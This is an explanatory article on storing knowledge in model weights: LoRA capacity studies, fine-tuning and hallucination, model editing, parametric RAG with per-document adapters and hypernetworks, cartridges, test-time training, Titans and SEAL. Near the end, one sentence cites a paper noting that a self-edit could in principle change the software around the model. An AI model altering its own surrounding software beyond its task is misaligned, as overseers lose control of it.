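Training all the weights of a large model is expensive, and the firm would have to keep a full copy of the model for every version. A LoRA adapter (the name is short for low-rank adaptation) avoids both problems. If W₀ is a frozen weight matrix that turns a vector of d_in numbers into one of d_out numbers, the corrected matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. The scale α is fixed. Training changes only A and B, which together contain r × (d_in + d_out) numbers. For a rank of 16 and input and output vectors of 4,096 numbers each, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072. The frozen matrix has 16.8 million, or 128 times as many.

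Rank 1 is the easiest case to picture. A is then a single row a, B is a single column b, and for an incoming vector x the adapter adds

(a · x) × b

to the output (ignoring the scale). The more x resembles a, the more of b it adds, much like a database entry with a as the key and b as the value. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 such pairs in each matrix it corrects. Training doesn't assign one fact to each pair, however, and a model has dozens or hundreds of matrices to correct. The file is small enough that some systems make a separate adapter for each document.

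### How many bits a weight can hold

Capacity estimates count information in bits. A fact with 64 equally likely values, such as a refund period of 1 to 64 days, takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits. If, after training, the model gives the right value a probability of one half, it has stored 5 bits and 1 bit of uncertainty remains.

Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people and trained models from scratch on them. Each person had a randomly assigned pronoun, a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. These details contain 47.6 bits per person, so the researchers could calculate the total number of bits in a data set. To estimate how much a model had stored, they compared this total with the loss on only the tokens that state the facts. Whatever its size and shape, a model stored about 2 bits per parameter, but only if each fact appeared about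 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, it stored about 1 bit per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens instead of text. A random sequence has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only if it has memorized it. As the researchers added sequences, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

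Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the method to adapters. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The memorized amount is

memorized bits = 704 − (−log₂ p(sequence))

or zero if that is negative, where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the whole sequence. Most of their measurements used a model with just 2.2 million parameters, because the amount stored keeps creeping up for a long time and they wanted to train for up to 256,000 steps.

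| What the researchers trained | Training text | Bits per trained parameter |
|---|---|---|
| New model, 1,000 exposures per fact (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Biographies | 2 |
| New model, 100 exposures per fact (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Biographies | 1 |
| New model (Morris and colleagues) | Random tokens | 3.6 |
| All weights of an existing model (Tan and colleagues) | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter on all layers (Tan and colleagues) | Random tokens | 3.4 |
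| Rank-5 adapter on feed-forward layers only (Tan and colleagues) | Random tokens | 3.1 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention layers only (Tan and colleagues) | Random tokens | 2.0 |

The estimates from random tokens are higher than those from biographies, probably because a model trained on biographies also has to use weights to learn the sentences around the facts. The rank-5 and rank-8 adapters had nearly the same number of parameters, so the difference between them comes from their placement in the model. This fits the common hypothesis that feed-forward layers store most facts. On larger models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter and were still improving when training stopped.

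The two 2026 studies of adapters disagree about which ranks are most efficient. Tan and colleagues found that higher-rank adapters store more per parameter, while Back and colleagues found that low ranks are the most efficient. The studies measured different things, and Back and colleagues looked for the largest set of facts an adapter could hold before its accuracy fell below a threshold. That number depends on the quality of the training as well as the space available, and the big adapters may not have been trained to their limit. Both studies agree that a bigger adapter holds more in total and that any adapter eventually fills up.

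### Room for 100,000 facts

At 50 bits each, the handbook's 100,000 facts come to 5 million bits. That is a generous allowance per fact, since all the details of one invented person came to slightly less than 50 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the facts need 2.5 million parameters, about as many as rank-16 adapters on 19 matrices have. Stored at 2 bytes per parameter, the adapters take up 5 MB. Llama 3 70B has 28,000 times as many parameters.

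Even under less favorable conditions, the handbook would need only a small share of a large model's weights. With 100 exposures per fact, the requirement doubles to 5 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, and at 100 exposures the capacity for useful facts dropped by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token at the start cut the loss to a factor of 2, apparently because the model could then distinguish it from the junk. With the 20-fold loss, the handbook would need 100 million parameters, about 0.14% of the weights of Llama 3 70B. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model could hold more facts than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together.

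The main obstacle is getting each fact into the weights, rather than finding room for it, and Tan and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model with an adapter of 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 ordinary examples mixed with 36 invented eight-digit identification numbers. Each number carries 26.4 bits, for a total of about 950, and an adapter of that size should have room for at least 4 million. Training went through the data three times. The model stored an average of 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the data, so its chance of writing that number correctly was still only about one in 4 million. It stored 18.9 bits of a number that appeared four times. For a number that appeared 16 times, it stored 23.8 bits and had roughly a one in six chance of writing it correctly.

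The model failed to learn some of these numbers reliably even after reading them 48 times, although nearly all of the adapter's capacity was unused. A refund period is much easier to learn because it has only a few plausible values. For two-digit codes that appeared four times, the model retained 5.4 of the 6.6 bits in each code. But the handbook will also contain account numbers, part codes and prices, and remembering only half of a part code is not useful.

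The model learned none of the secrets through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers instead of showing it the text. A reward can only strengthen an answer the model has already produced, and the model never guessed any of the eight-digit numbers. For the same reason, the firm can't expect to teach the model its refund rule by having employees click a thumbs-up on correct answers, unless something else first leads the model to say "45 days".

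### Forgetting and made-up answers

Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the current text, regardless of what else those weights do. The resulting loss of old knowledge or skills is called catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues suggest it as one of two explanations for why training on their original documents made the model worse, the other being the documents' lack of variety. They limited the damage with replay, mixing general web text into the new training data so that training continued to exercise the model's old skills.

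Fine-tuning models on unfamiliar facts also seems to make them hallucinate more. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples containing facts the model didn't already know, then tested it on closed-book questions. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than examples that matched what it knew. As it learned them, its rate of made-up answers rose in proportion.

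*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tracked a model's accuracy during fine-tuning. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the format of the questions, and its accuracy on facts it already knew that were not in the fine-tuning data peaked at 93%. As it then learned the new facts, accuracy on the old ones fell by about 15 points, and the fall stopped when it had finished learning them. When the researchers removed the unfamiliar facts from the fine-tuning data and repeated the run, accuracy on the old facts stayed level. This makes it fairly clear that the new facts, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the drop.

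The firm could protect what the model already knows by stopping after a pass or two through the handbook, but by then the model would have learned little of it.

How the new facts do this is less settled. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, and other work in which models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar training examples. The refund chatbot might start saying "45 days" when a customer asks how long delivery takes, or it might learn from thousands of confident answers about things it had never heard of to answer confidently when it doesn't know.

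A LoRA adapter makes this damage reversible, because deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. The damage still occurs while the adapter is attached, because its correction applies to every input, including questions unrelated to the handbook.

### Editing one fact at a time

Retraining on a large amount of generated text looks excessive for a single change, such as 30 days to 45. Model editing tries to change one fact directly. The best-known methods, ROME (2022) and its successor MEMIT (2023), locate the feed-forward layers that appear to store the fact and change only the weights in those layers.

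ROME treats a matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table, in which multiplying W by a key vector k gives a value vector. To change the refund period, it finds the key k* that the model computes for the firm's refund policy and a value v* that would make the model write "45". It then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) × uᵀ

where u is a vector chosen so that u · k* = 1. Multiplying W′ by k* now gives exactly v*. The correction has the same form as a rank-1 adapter, but the program calculates it in one go instead of training it.

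Each edit also changes the output for any other key k by (v* − W k*) × (u · k), which is zero only if k is at right angles to u. ROME picks u to keep this disturbance small on average, and for one edit it usually is. But a space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and the table already held facts before the first edit, so each new edit slightly disturbs the facts stored earlier, including previous edits. If the disturbances point in random directions, their sum grows with the square root of their number, so after 10,000 edits it is about 100 times as large as after one. In practice, long series of edits have done more damage than that. Applying ROME edits one after another to models of that period degraded them gradually and sometimes abruptly left them unable to write sensible text. MEMIT spreads its changes over several layers and solves for thousands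 of edits together, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

Yang and colleagues distinguish editing, which changes single facts about a sentence long, from their own goal of teaching a model a set of documents. A handbook contains exceptions, reasons and procedures that can't be reduced to a subject and a value. Like other updates to the weights, an edit to even a simple fact often fails to change what follows from it. Deductive closure training, another method Yang and colleagues describe, addresses this by having the model work out the consequences of the new fact, then fine-tuning it on those as well. This changes a fact more reliably, but it is slower than an edit because it again requires generating text and training on it.

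## Turning documents into loadable weights

Model editing and fine-tuning change a model for every question it answers, but a LoRA adapter is small enough to attach for one question and remove afterwards. A firm can therefore keep its library outside the model, as in ordinary RAG, and load a document as weights instead of pasting its text into the prompt.

### One adapter per document

Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built such a system. It does most of its work before anyone asks a question:

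1. A language model rewrites each document in different words and generates questions and answers about it. The main experiments used one rewrite and three question-answer pairs per document.
2. The system trains a separate adapter of rank 2 for each document, on the feed-forward layers only.
3. When a question arrives, an ordinary search picks the best documents, here the top three from a keyword search.
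4. The system adds up the three adapters' corrections and attaches the sum to the model, which answers from the question alone, with no documents in its input.

For Llama 3 8B, each adapter has 2.36 million numbers and takes up 4.72 MB. Adapters for the handbook's 5,000 documents would take up 23.6 GB, over a thousand times as much as the text, which is about 20 MB. An adapter's size depends on the model and the rank, so a one-line notice takes as much space as a long policy. But 23.6 GB is little disk space for a firm, and an adapter is much smaller than the KV cache it replaces. The cache for a 1,000-token document takes up 131 MB, about 28 times as much as the adapter.

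Preparing an adapter takes about as much computation as processing the document 12 times. If each question would otherwise bring six documents into the input, the adapters make up for this computation after two questions per document, or 10,000 questions for the handbook. With three documents per question, as in the experiments, it would take 20,000 questions.

Su, Yan and colleagues scored answers with F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer (100 is a perfect match). Llama 3 8B scored as follows on four sets of questions about Wikipedia:

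| Questions | Retrieved text | Adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 33.7 | 39.3 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA | 22.8 | 35.6 | 45.6 |
| PopQA | 16.1 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 35.5 | 45.4 | 47.3 |

A smaller Llama with 1 billion parameters did worse with adapters than with text on two of the four sets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, adapters cut the time per answer by about 12%, from 3.03 seconds with retrieved text to 2.66 seconds, which includes 0.32 seconds to merge and load the adapters. Using adapters and text together was slower than using text alone.

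The researchers raised Llama 3 8B's score on HotpotQA further, from 35.6 to 45.0, by starting every document's adapter from one already trained on 600 ordinary question-answer pairs. Those pairs came from other questions, so they taught the model how to answer this type of question and probably nothing about the documents. Some of an adapter's benefit therefore comes from learning the style of the task.

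### Imitating a model that has read the text

Su and colleagues trained their adapters to predict the next token. Context distillation instead trains the adapted model to behave as the original model does when the document is in its input. The original model, with the refund page in front of it, acts as the teacher. The student is the same model with the adapter and without the page. Training lowers the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions:

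loss = sum over tokens of p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student)

Suppose the teacher gives "45" a probability of 0.90, "30" a probability of 0.05, and everything else 0.05 in total. If the student's corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.60 and 0.38, the loss is 3.2. The loss reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so the student learns how much probability to give each alternative as well as which token is right.

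Context distillation doesn't always work better than ordinary training on generated text. Back and colleagues compared adapters made with each method on Llama 3.1 8B, with no document in the input. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the distilled adapter scored 29.1 and the ordinary one 27.1. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long texts, the distilled adapter got only 30.2% right, compared with 42.4% for the ordinary one and 32.0% for the model with no adapter.

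### Networks that write the adapter

Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters*, measured an adapter training time of 15 seconds per document on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. At that rate, the handbook would take 21 hours, and a correction to the refund page would not take effect until its adapter had been retrained.

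A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, removes this step. Once trained, it produces an adapter directly from a document. DyPRAG, a system from 2025, first trains ordinary adapters for a collection of documents and then trains a hypernetwork to reproduce them. The adapters can then be deleted, leaving only the hypernetwork, which takes about 30 MB for Llama 3 8B. DyPRAG creates adapters on demand, and answering a question took 0.75 seconds on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.56 seconds for stored adapters and 1.20 seconds for retrieved text. But it summarizes each document as the model's vector for the final token, which gives the hypernetwork very little information to build an adapter from, and Su, Mo and colleagues found DyPRAG less accurate than the stored adapters.

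Doc-to-LoRA (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) uses much more of the document. The base model reads the text once, and the hypernetwork turns the vectors for all its tokens into a pair of adapter matrices for each layer. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes the hypernetwork's training as learning context distillation itself over many documents, so that a new document needs only a single pass. That pass takes about as much computation as reading the document in an ordinary prompt, but the system can save the result for later questions. Related designs differ mainly in how they connect the document to the adapter. SHINE, for example, appends special memory tokens to the text and builds the adapter from the model's vectors for those tokens.

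A hypernetwork appeals to the firm mainly because it could replace the refund page's adapter almost as soon as someone edits the page.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, combined a hypernetwork with distillation in a system called DistilledPRAG. It joins all the retrieved documents and generates one adapter from them, so it never has to merge adapters. The student's input has a meaningless placeholder in place of each document token, which gives it the same layout as the teacher's input. Training on 289,079 generated questions matched the student's internal vectors and output to the teacher's.

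One aim of turning documents into adapters is to let a firm use a model in the cloud without uploading the text of its documents. An adapter protects secrets poorly, however, because it is made to let a model answer questions about the document, and anyone who obtains both the adapter and the base model can ask those questions. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) does this deliberately, loading an adapter into the model and asking it about a document that isn't in the prompt.

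### A few shared adapters

Su, Mo and colleagues tried another way to reduce storage and training. Their system, Poly-PRAG, trains about 20 adapters for the entire collection and learns, for each document, how much of each adapter to mix in at each layer. One adapter might end up holding something useful for every document about deliveries. The mixing proportions for each document are a short list of numbers, and the adapters stay in memory between questions.

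With eight shared adapters on Llama 3 8B, the files took up 218 MB. Training on the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 4.8 seconds per document instead of 15. Answers took 0.40 seconds, but the same model took 0.56 seconds with no documents or adapters, so part of the speed must come from something other than leaving documents out of the prompt, such as shorter answers. To add a document later, the system can freeze the adapters and learn only the proportions in which to mix them for that document. In one test, this lowered the F1 score by about one point.

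These results come from about 300 documents per test, and Su, Mo and colleagues acknowledge that larger collections may need more adapters. They don't measure how sharing adapters affects deletion and access control. With one adapter per document, the firm can delete a single document's adapter or withhold it from some employees. Once 5,000 documents share 20 adapters, it is hard to remove or restrict just one document, as it is with a model trained on all of them.

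### Disagreements between the comparisons

Su, Mo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both reran the earlier systems on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, using the same four question sets. Their average F1 scores are hard to reconcile:

| Method | Su, Mo and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 33.0 | not reported |
| Retrieved text | 31.2 | 33.8 |
| One adapter per document | 41.6 | 28.2 |
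| DyPRAG | 37.2 | 29.6 |
| Poly-PRAG | 42.7 | not tested |
| DistilledPRAG | not tested | 36.1 |

One adapter per document beats retrieved text by 10 points in the first column and trails it by almost 6 in the second. Each team found that its own system performed best. DistilledPRAG's lead over retrieved text came largely from 2WikiMultihopQA, and the team had generated the system's training questions from documents in that dataset's training set. Retrieved text did better on HotpotQA and PopQA, which the team hadn't used for training.

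A more basic problem is that the model in Su, Mo and colleagues' test did slightly worse with retrieved text than with none, as the "no documents" row shows. The search or the prompt must therefore have been poor, and beating such a baseline is weak evidence that adapters would beat a good RAG system. The questions are also about Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly read in training, so an adapter may only need to help the model recall a fact already in its weights. The firm's refund period is not in the weights.

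### Cartridges

In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) avoided the Wikipedia problem by testing on patient records, research papers, stories, earnings reports and IT support notes. Without the documents, their model, Qwen3-8B, averaged only 24.9 out of 100. They compared adapters with Cartridges, a 2025 method that falls between keeping documents in context and storing them in weights.

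A cartridge is a short KV cache that training produces in place of the one a model would compute by reading. For a 1,000-token page, it might contain the keys and values of 50 tokens that don't correspond to any actual text. The system makes it as follows:

1. A language model writes about 20 questions on each part of the document.
2. The target model answers them with that part of the document in its input, and the system records the probabilities behind each answer.
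3. Training adjusts the numbers in the cartridge, leaving the model's weights frozen, until the model with the cartridge gives nearly the same probabilities without the document.
4. At question time, the system loads the cartridge, and the model attends to it as if it had just read something.

A cartridge is a KV cache whose values come from training. Unlike an ordinary KV cache, which counts as context memory, it isn't fully determined by the input text and the weights. It resembles weights in that people can't read it and it works with only one model. It also works through attention, takes up room in the context window, and adds some computation to every token the model writes, as context does.

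When the researchers supplied the right document for each question, the average scores were:

| What the model had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.9 |
| The document's text | 73.6 |
| A cartridge half the size of the document's cache | 70.6 |
| A LoRA adapter of rank 64 | 64.5 |
| All its weights fine-tuned on the document | 59.8 |

Cartridges kept most of their accuracy even when they were far smaller. On the patient records, the score fell from 81.1 to 77.3 when the cartridge shrank from half the size of the cache to a hundredth. Earnings reports were an exception. In a test with ten retrieved reports, the score fell from 50.7 with the half-size cartridges to 22.1 with cartridges a twentieth of the size. Those reports are full of figures, as are the handbook's price lists.

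With Qwen3-8B, the full cache for the whole handbook would take 737 GB. Cartridges would take about 37 GB at a twentieth of that size and about 7 GB at a hundredth, so they are smaller than a library of rank-2 adapters only if the compression is extreme. Ten cartridges replacing 120,000 tokens of text loaded in 30 to 50 milliseconds, whereas reading the text took 400 to 800 milliseconds.

Loading a cartridge also lowered the model's scores on unrelated tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions by 6% on average, mostly because of coding. The LoRA adapters didn't lower these scores, while fine-tuning all the weights lowered them a lot.

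### Several documents at once

The system still has to choose which adapters or cartridges to load, and it does so with an ordinary search. If the search misses a page, the system doesn't load that page's adapter. Back and colleagues tested this on their 15 machine-learning papers, with one adapter per paper. When a text search chose the adapter, the answers were much worse than when the researchers supplied the right one, and could be worse than those of a single adapter trained on all 15 papers.

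A text-based system can guard against a bad search by pasting in ten chunks instead of one. This is much harder with adapters, because loading several means merging their corrections into the same weights. Suppose the model alone scores "30" 3.4 points higher than "45", with probabilities of 60% and 2%. The refund page's adapter adds 6 points to "45", so "45" wins by 2.6. If the system averages that adapter with two irrelevant ones that don't affect either number, the correction shrinks to 2 points and "30" wins by 1.4. Adding the corrections, as Su and colleagues did, keeps the 6 points but also applies the irrelevant adapters at full strength, which may change the scores of other tokens. Both calculations assume that corrections simply add up, which is only roughly true across many layers. Back and colleagues found that plain adding made the total change to the weights far too large and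 ruined the answers, and that scaling the change down mostly fixed the problem.

Even a careful merge loses information. When Back and colleagues merged only adapters for documents that the question needed, quality fell with each adapter added, from one to five. On the IT support notes, Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the score with averaged LoRA adapters dropped from 57.4 with one retrieved document to 23.5 with three. On the earnings reports, it dropped from 34.5 to 4.9. Bigger adapters and cleverer merging formulas didn't help.

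Cartridges worked well in combination because the system can place them one after another, as it would with text, and attention can pick out the relevant entries. On the patient records, the score rose from 70.8 with one retrieved document to 83.2 with ten. Across the five collections, cartridges matched ordinary RAG and beat the merged adapters by 29 points. They need training to work together, since the original version combined poorly.

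Training one adapter on a whole group of documents is another way to avoid merging. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for 150 Wikipedia articles and tested them on fill-in-the-blank sentences without the article. For groups of 16 to 32 articles, merged adapters kept only 12–16% of the advantage that each article's own adapter had over the plain model, and the true figure could be zero. One adapter trained on the whole group kept 94%. The firm could therefore train an adapter for each small group of related policies, but would have to retrain it whenever one of them changed. The approach has limits. A single adapter for all 380 earnings reports scored only 13.0 in Rakotonirina and colleagues' test with three retrieved documents.

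Adapters from hypernetworks may be easier to combine. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Merger* that adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE resemble one another much more than separately trained adapters do. Merging the hypernetwork's internal vectors for several documents and then producing a single adapter from the result consistently worked better than merging the finished adapters.

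### What an adapter adds to the text

In Su and colleagues' table, adapters and text together scored highest, and Back and colleagues concluded that the two complement each other. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when an adapter starts to help in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*. They trained an adapter for each of 40 long documents, put the document in the model's input, and then deleted a growing share of its KV cache, keeping the entries that seemed most important. At each stage they scored the answers with and without the adapter, using ROUGE-L, another 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a reference answer.

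With most of the cache intact, the adapter added little, and on NarrativeQA it sometimes hurt. With 99% deleted, which left about 160 tokens of a 16,000-token story, it gave about half the benefit it gave with the document gone entirely. That full benefit was about 13 points on the stories and 15 to 21 on patient records. The researchers always supplied the right adapter, so a real system would gain less. The firm's chatbot reads ten chunks, or 5,000 tokens, which is few enough to keep in full, and adapters add least when the text is kept. An adapter makes more sense for a long contract that people ask about all day on a server short of memory.

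Zuo and colleagues also found that the model usually did best with the adapter off while it read the document and on only while it wrote the answer. This fits the idea that the adapter stores facts, since it doesn't seem to improve reading.

Adapters trained on questions and answers alone scored 19 to 26 without the document, but only 11 to 13 when the training examples also included the source passage, presumably because the model could copy the answer from the passage instead of storing it in the weights. Parametric RAG also includes the rewritten document in its training examples, but it trains on the document's text as well as the answers. *FCPRAG* (2026), a later variant, mixes in examples without the passage to get the facts stored in the weights.

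Pulici and colleagues tested what an adapter learns when the document is in the input during training. They gave Llama 3.1 8B an article together with an adapter trained on a different, randomly chosen article. The wrong adapter produced 82% of the right one's improvement. Without the article in the input, the wrong adapter produced 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the benefit of using an adapter alongside text therefore came from a general habit of extracting short answers in the expected format, which every adapter had learned. The test probably overstated the value of this habit, because the plain model's prompts didn't use the chat format it was trained on.

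The same habit may explain why Back and colleagues saw such uneven gains from combining adapters with text. On NarrativeQA, which rewards wording close to the reference answer, adding merged adapters to retrieved chunks raised Qwen3-8B's score from 31.2 to 37.6. On QuALITY, which is multiple choice, the same addition left Qwen3-8B almost unchanged (64.5 to 64.3) and lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 63.8 to 60.3. With the full text instead of chunks, the adapters raised Qwen3-8B's QuALITY score from 72.9 to 76.3 but lowered Llama's by about a point.

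A system can also learn the task behavior just once. *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) first trains a shared adapter for the type of task, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter for each document on top. At question time, the system applies the shared adapter once and merges only the document adapters, which no longer each carry a copy of the task behavior.

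## Models that change their weights while in use

The adapters and cartridges described so far are trained separately from the model's ordinary use. In other designs, the model updates its weights from text during use, either while it reads, partway through a long task, or between tasks. Some of these designs discard the changes once the model is done with the document that caused them, and others are meant to keep them.

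### Training on the text while reading it

Test-time training treats the input as training data. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that reads like this:

1. The model reads 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it. Its attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens.
2. The program computes the ordinary next-token loss on those 1,000 predictions.
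3. It takes one gradient step on the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network and leaves everything else frozen.
4. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights.

When the model writes, the program does the same after every 1,000 tokens of output. Each new document starts from the original weights. If the refund page has dropped out of the 8,000-token window, any information the model still has from it is in the updated layers.

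Taking such steps on an ordinary model helps very little, because its training prepared it to predict well with fixed weights. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained in two loops. The inner loop takes these steps, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the loss is low after them. They also gave each updated block a second feed-forward layer that never changes, to protect what the model had already learned.

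The models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 164 billion tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens of context, their loss stayed slightly below that of a transformer with full attention, while two recurrent designs, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, did worse relative to the transformer as the text grew. The models' time per token doesn't depend on context length, so at 128,000 tokens they read 2.7 times as fast as the full transformer. *The Memory Problem*, from the newsletter AI Central, gives a 35-fold speedup at 2 million tokens, but the published loss measurements stop at 128,000.

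The model was very poor at looking things up. In the easiest of three needle tests, it had to find a number hidden in irrelevant text. The table shows how often it succeeded, in percent, next to the share of the text that its attention window covered:

| Tokens of text | Share inside the window | Test-time training | Same window, no updates | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
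| 16,000 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 100 |
| 32,000 | 25 | 24 | 26 | 100 |
| 64,000 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 100 |
| 128,000 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 99 |

The success rate almost exactly equals the chance that the number was in the last 8,000 tokens, so writing the text into the weights seems to have added nothing to exact recall. Tandon and colleagues agree, explaining that their method compresses the text and so drops details that look irrelevant.

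As in the tests of reciting a text, a model can have a low average loss and still fail at recall. A refund chatbot that changes its weights while in use might pick up the handbook's vocabulary and still get the return period wrong. Some of the gain also doesn't come from memory, since the model already had a lower loss than a model with full attention in the first 1,000 tokens, before any weight had changed. This is probably because its starting weights only had to be good at predicting the text immediately ahead.

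*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) keeps full attention and trains only the part of the model that computes the queries, taking a few gradient steps on the given text. It attributes failures on long inputs to attention being spread across too many tokens, and finds that these updates improve accuracy more than using the same computation for extra reasoning. The text stays in the KV cache, so the model can still look up exact details, but the method doesn't shrink the cache.

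### Titans and the size of a surprise

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, a design from Google, put the changing weights in a separate small network that works next to attention. Each token supplies a key and a value, and the small network learns to produce the value when given the key. Its loss is the squared difference between what it produces and the true value:

loss = (memory(key) − value)²

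The gradient of this loss measures surprise. For example, a memory might have a single weight, currently 30, and a key of 1. If the text supplies the value 45, the gradient is 2 × (30 − 45) = −30, and with a step size of 0.25 the weight moves to 37.5. A second mention of 45 moves it to 41.25. If the first value supplied had been 30, the gradient would have been zero and the weight would not have changed.

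Two additions make the memory more useful over long texts:

update = carry-over × last update − step size × gradient

new memory = (1 − forgetting) × old memory + update

Surprise carries over from one step to the next, so the sentences after a surprising one also change the memory, even if they are unremarkable. The forgetting rate ranges from 0, which leaves the memory unchanged, to 1, which erases it. A constant rate of 1% per step would leave only 37% of a stored value after 100 steps, so the network learns to set the rate according to the input. In one long-context test, removing forgetting lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 85.6%, and removing the carry-over instead lowered it to 87.1%.

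These weight changes last for one input. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up, uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "training", because no skill carries over once the system clears the memory.

Titans has far better reported recall than Tandon and colleagues' model. On three needle tests with 16,000 tokens, the best version of Titans found 95% to 98% of the needles, while Mamba 2 found 5% or fewer. On BABILong, a test with facts scattered through extremely long documents, a small Titans model did better than GPT-4. That comparison favoured Titans because it had been trained on the task beforehand and GPT-4 had not.

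These results are hard to reconcile with Tandon and colleagues' test of a closely related method, which also learns to predict values from keys. That method found 43% of the easiest needles at 16,000 tokens and 1% at 128,000. Tandon and colleagues didn't test Titans itself. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that missing code and several vague design choices made the original results difficult to reproduce. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama 3 70B.

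### Studying a long context during a task

InfiniteICL, a 2025 method from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, makes a larger change to the weights that serves a whole task. According to AI Central, the model writes questions and answers about each segment of a long context, a selection step filters them, and a program trains a LoRA adapter on the remaining pairs. The model then continues the task with the adapter attached and much less text in its input. The procedure resembles training an adapter on a handbook, except that the training material comes from the text accumulated during the current task.

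InfiniteICL cut the input by 90% while matching or beating the full text. On tasks of up to 2 million tokens, it beat the full text with 0.4% of the input, or 8,000 tokens at the longest length. Models of early 2025 handled such long inputs badly, so the full text was an easy baseline. At the most extreme compression, InfiniteICL kept a little over 62% of the accuracy that the full context gave.

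An adapter used for only one task can still harm the model during that task. *Latent Context Compilation*, a 2026 method that AI Central also describes, compresses a context 16-fold into a few artificial tokens and leaves the model's weights frozen. In its comparison, models using InfiniteICL or the similar Temp-LoRA lost some of their general abilities.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training text

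*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system meant to make lasting changes to a model's weights. SEAL gives the model a passage and asks it to write a "self-edit", which for factual texts is a list of statements that follow from the passage. It then trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, with the ordinary next-token loss.

The model learns to write better lists through reinforcement learning. For each of 50 practice passages it writes five lists, the program trains an adapter on each, and each adapted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The list that led to the best answers becomes an example for the model to imitate. Two rounds were enough to overtake lists written by GPT-4.1. Qwen2.5-7B answered these percentages of questions correctly without the passage:

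| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own list, before the practice | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and its own list, after the practice | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The model still got more than half of the questions wrong, even though it easily understands the passages when they are in the input. The choice of instruction mattered as much as the practice. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, it answered 49.4% of the questions correctly with no practice and 55.6% after two rounds.

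The researchers also let SEAL choose its own training settings for visual puzzles, using a 1-billion-parameter model. It succeeded in 72.5% of its attempts at eight test puzzles, up from 20% before the practice. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight, but the researchers had picked puzzles that it could solve with those settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the software around the model. SEAL's self-edits contain only training data and settings.

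### Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) combines the ideas behind Titans and SEAL. It builds on *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), which treats a model as a set of smaller learning problems nested inside one another. In the sleep framework, feed-forward blocks in a chain update at different speeds, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. Fast blocks hold recent material and soon overwrite it, while slow blocks keep their contents for longer.

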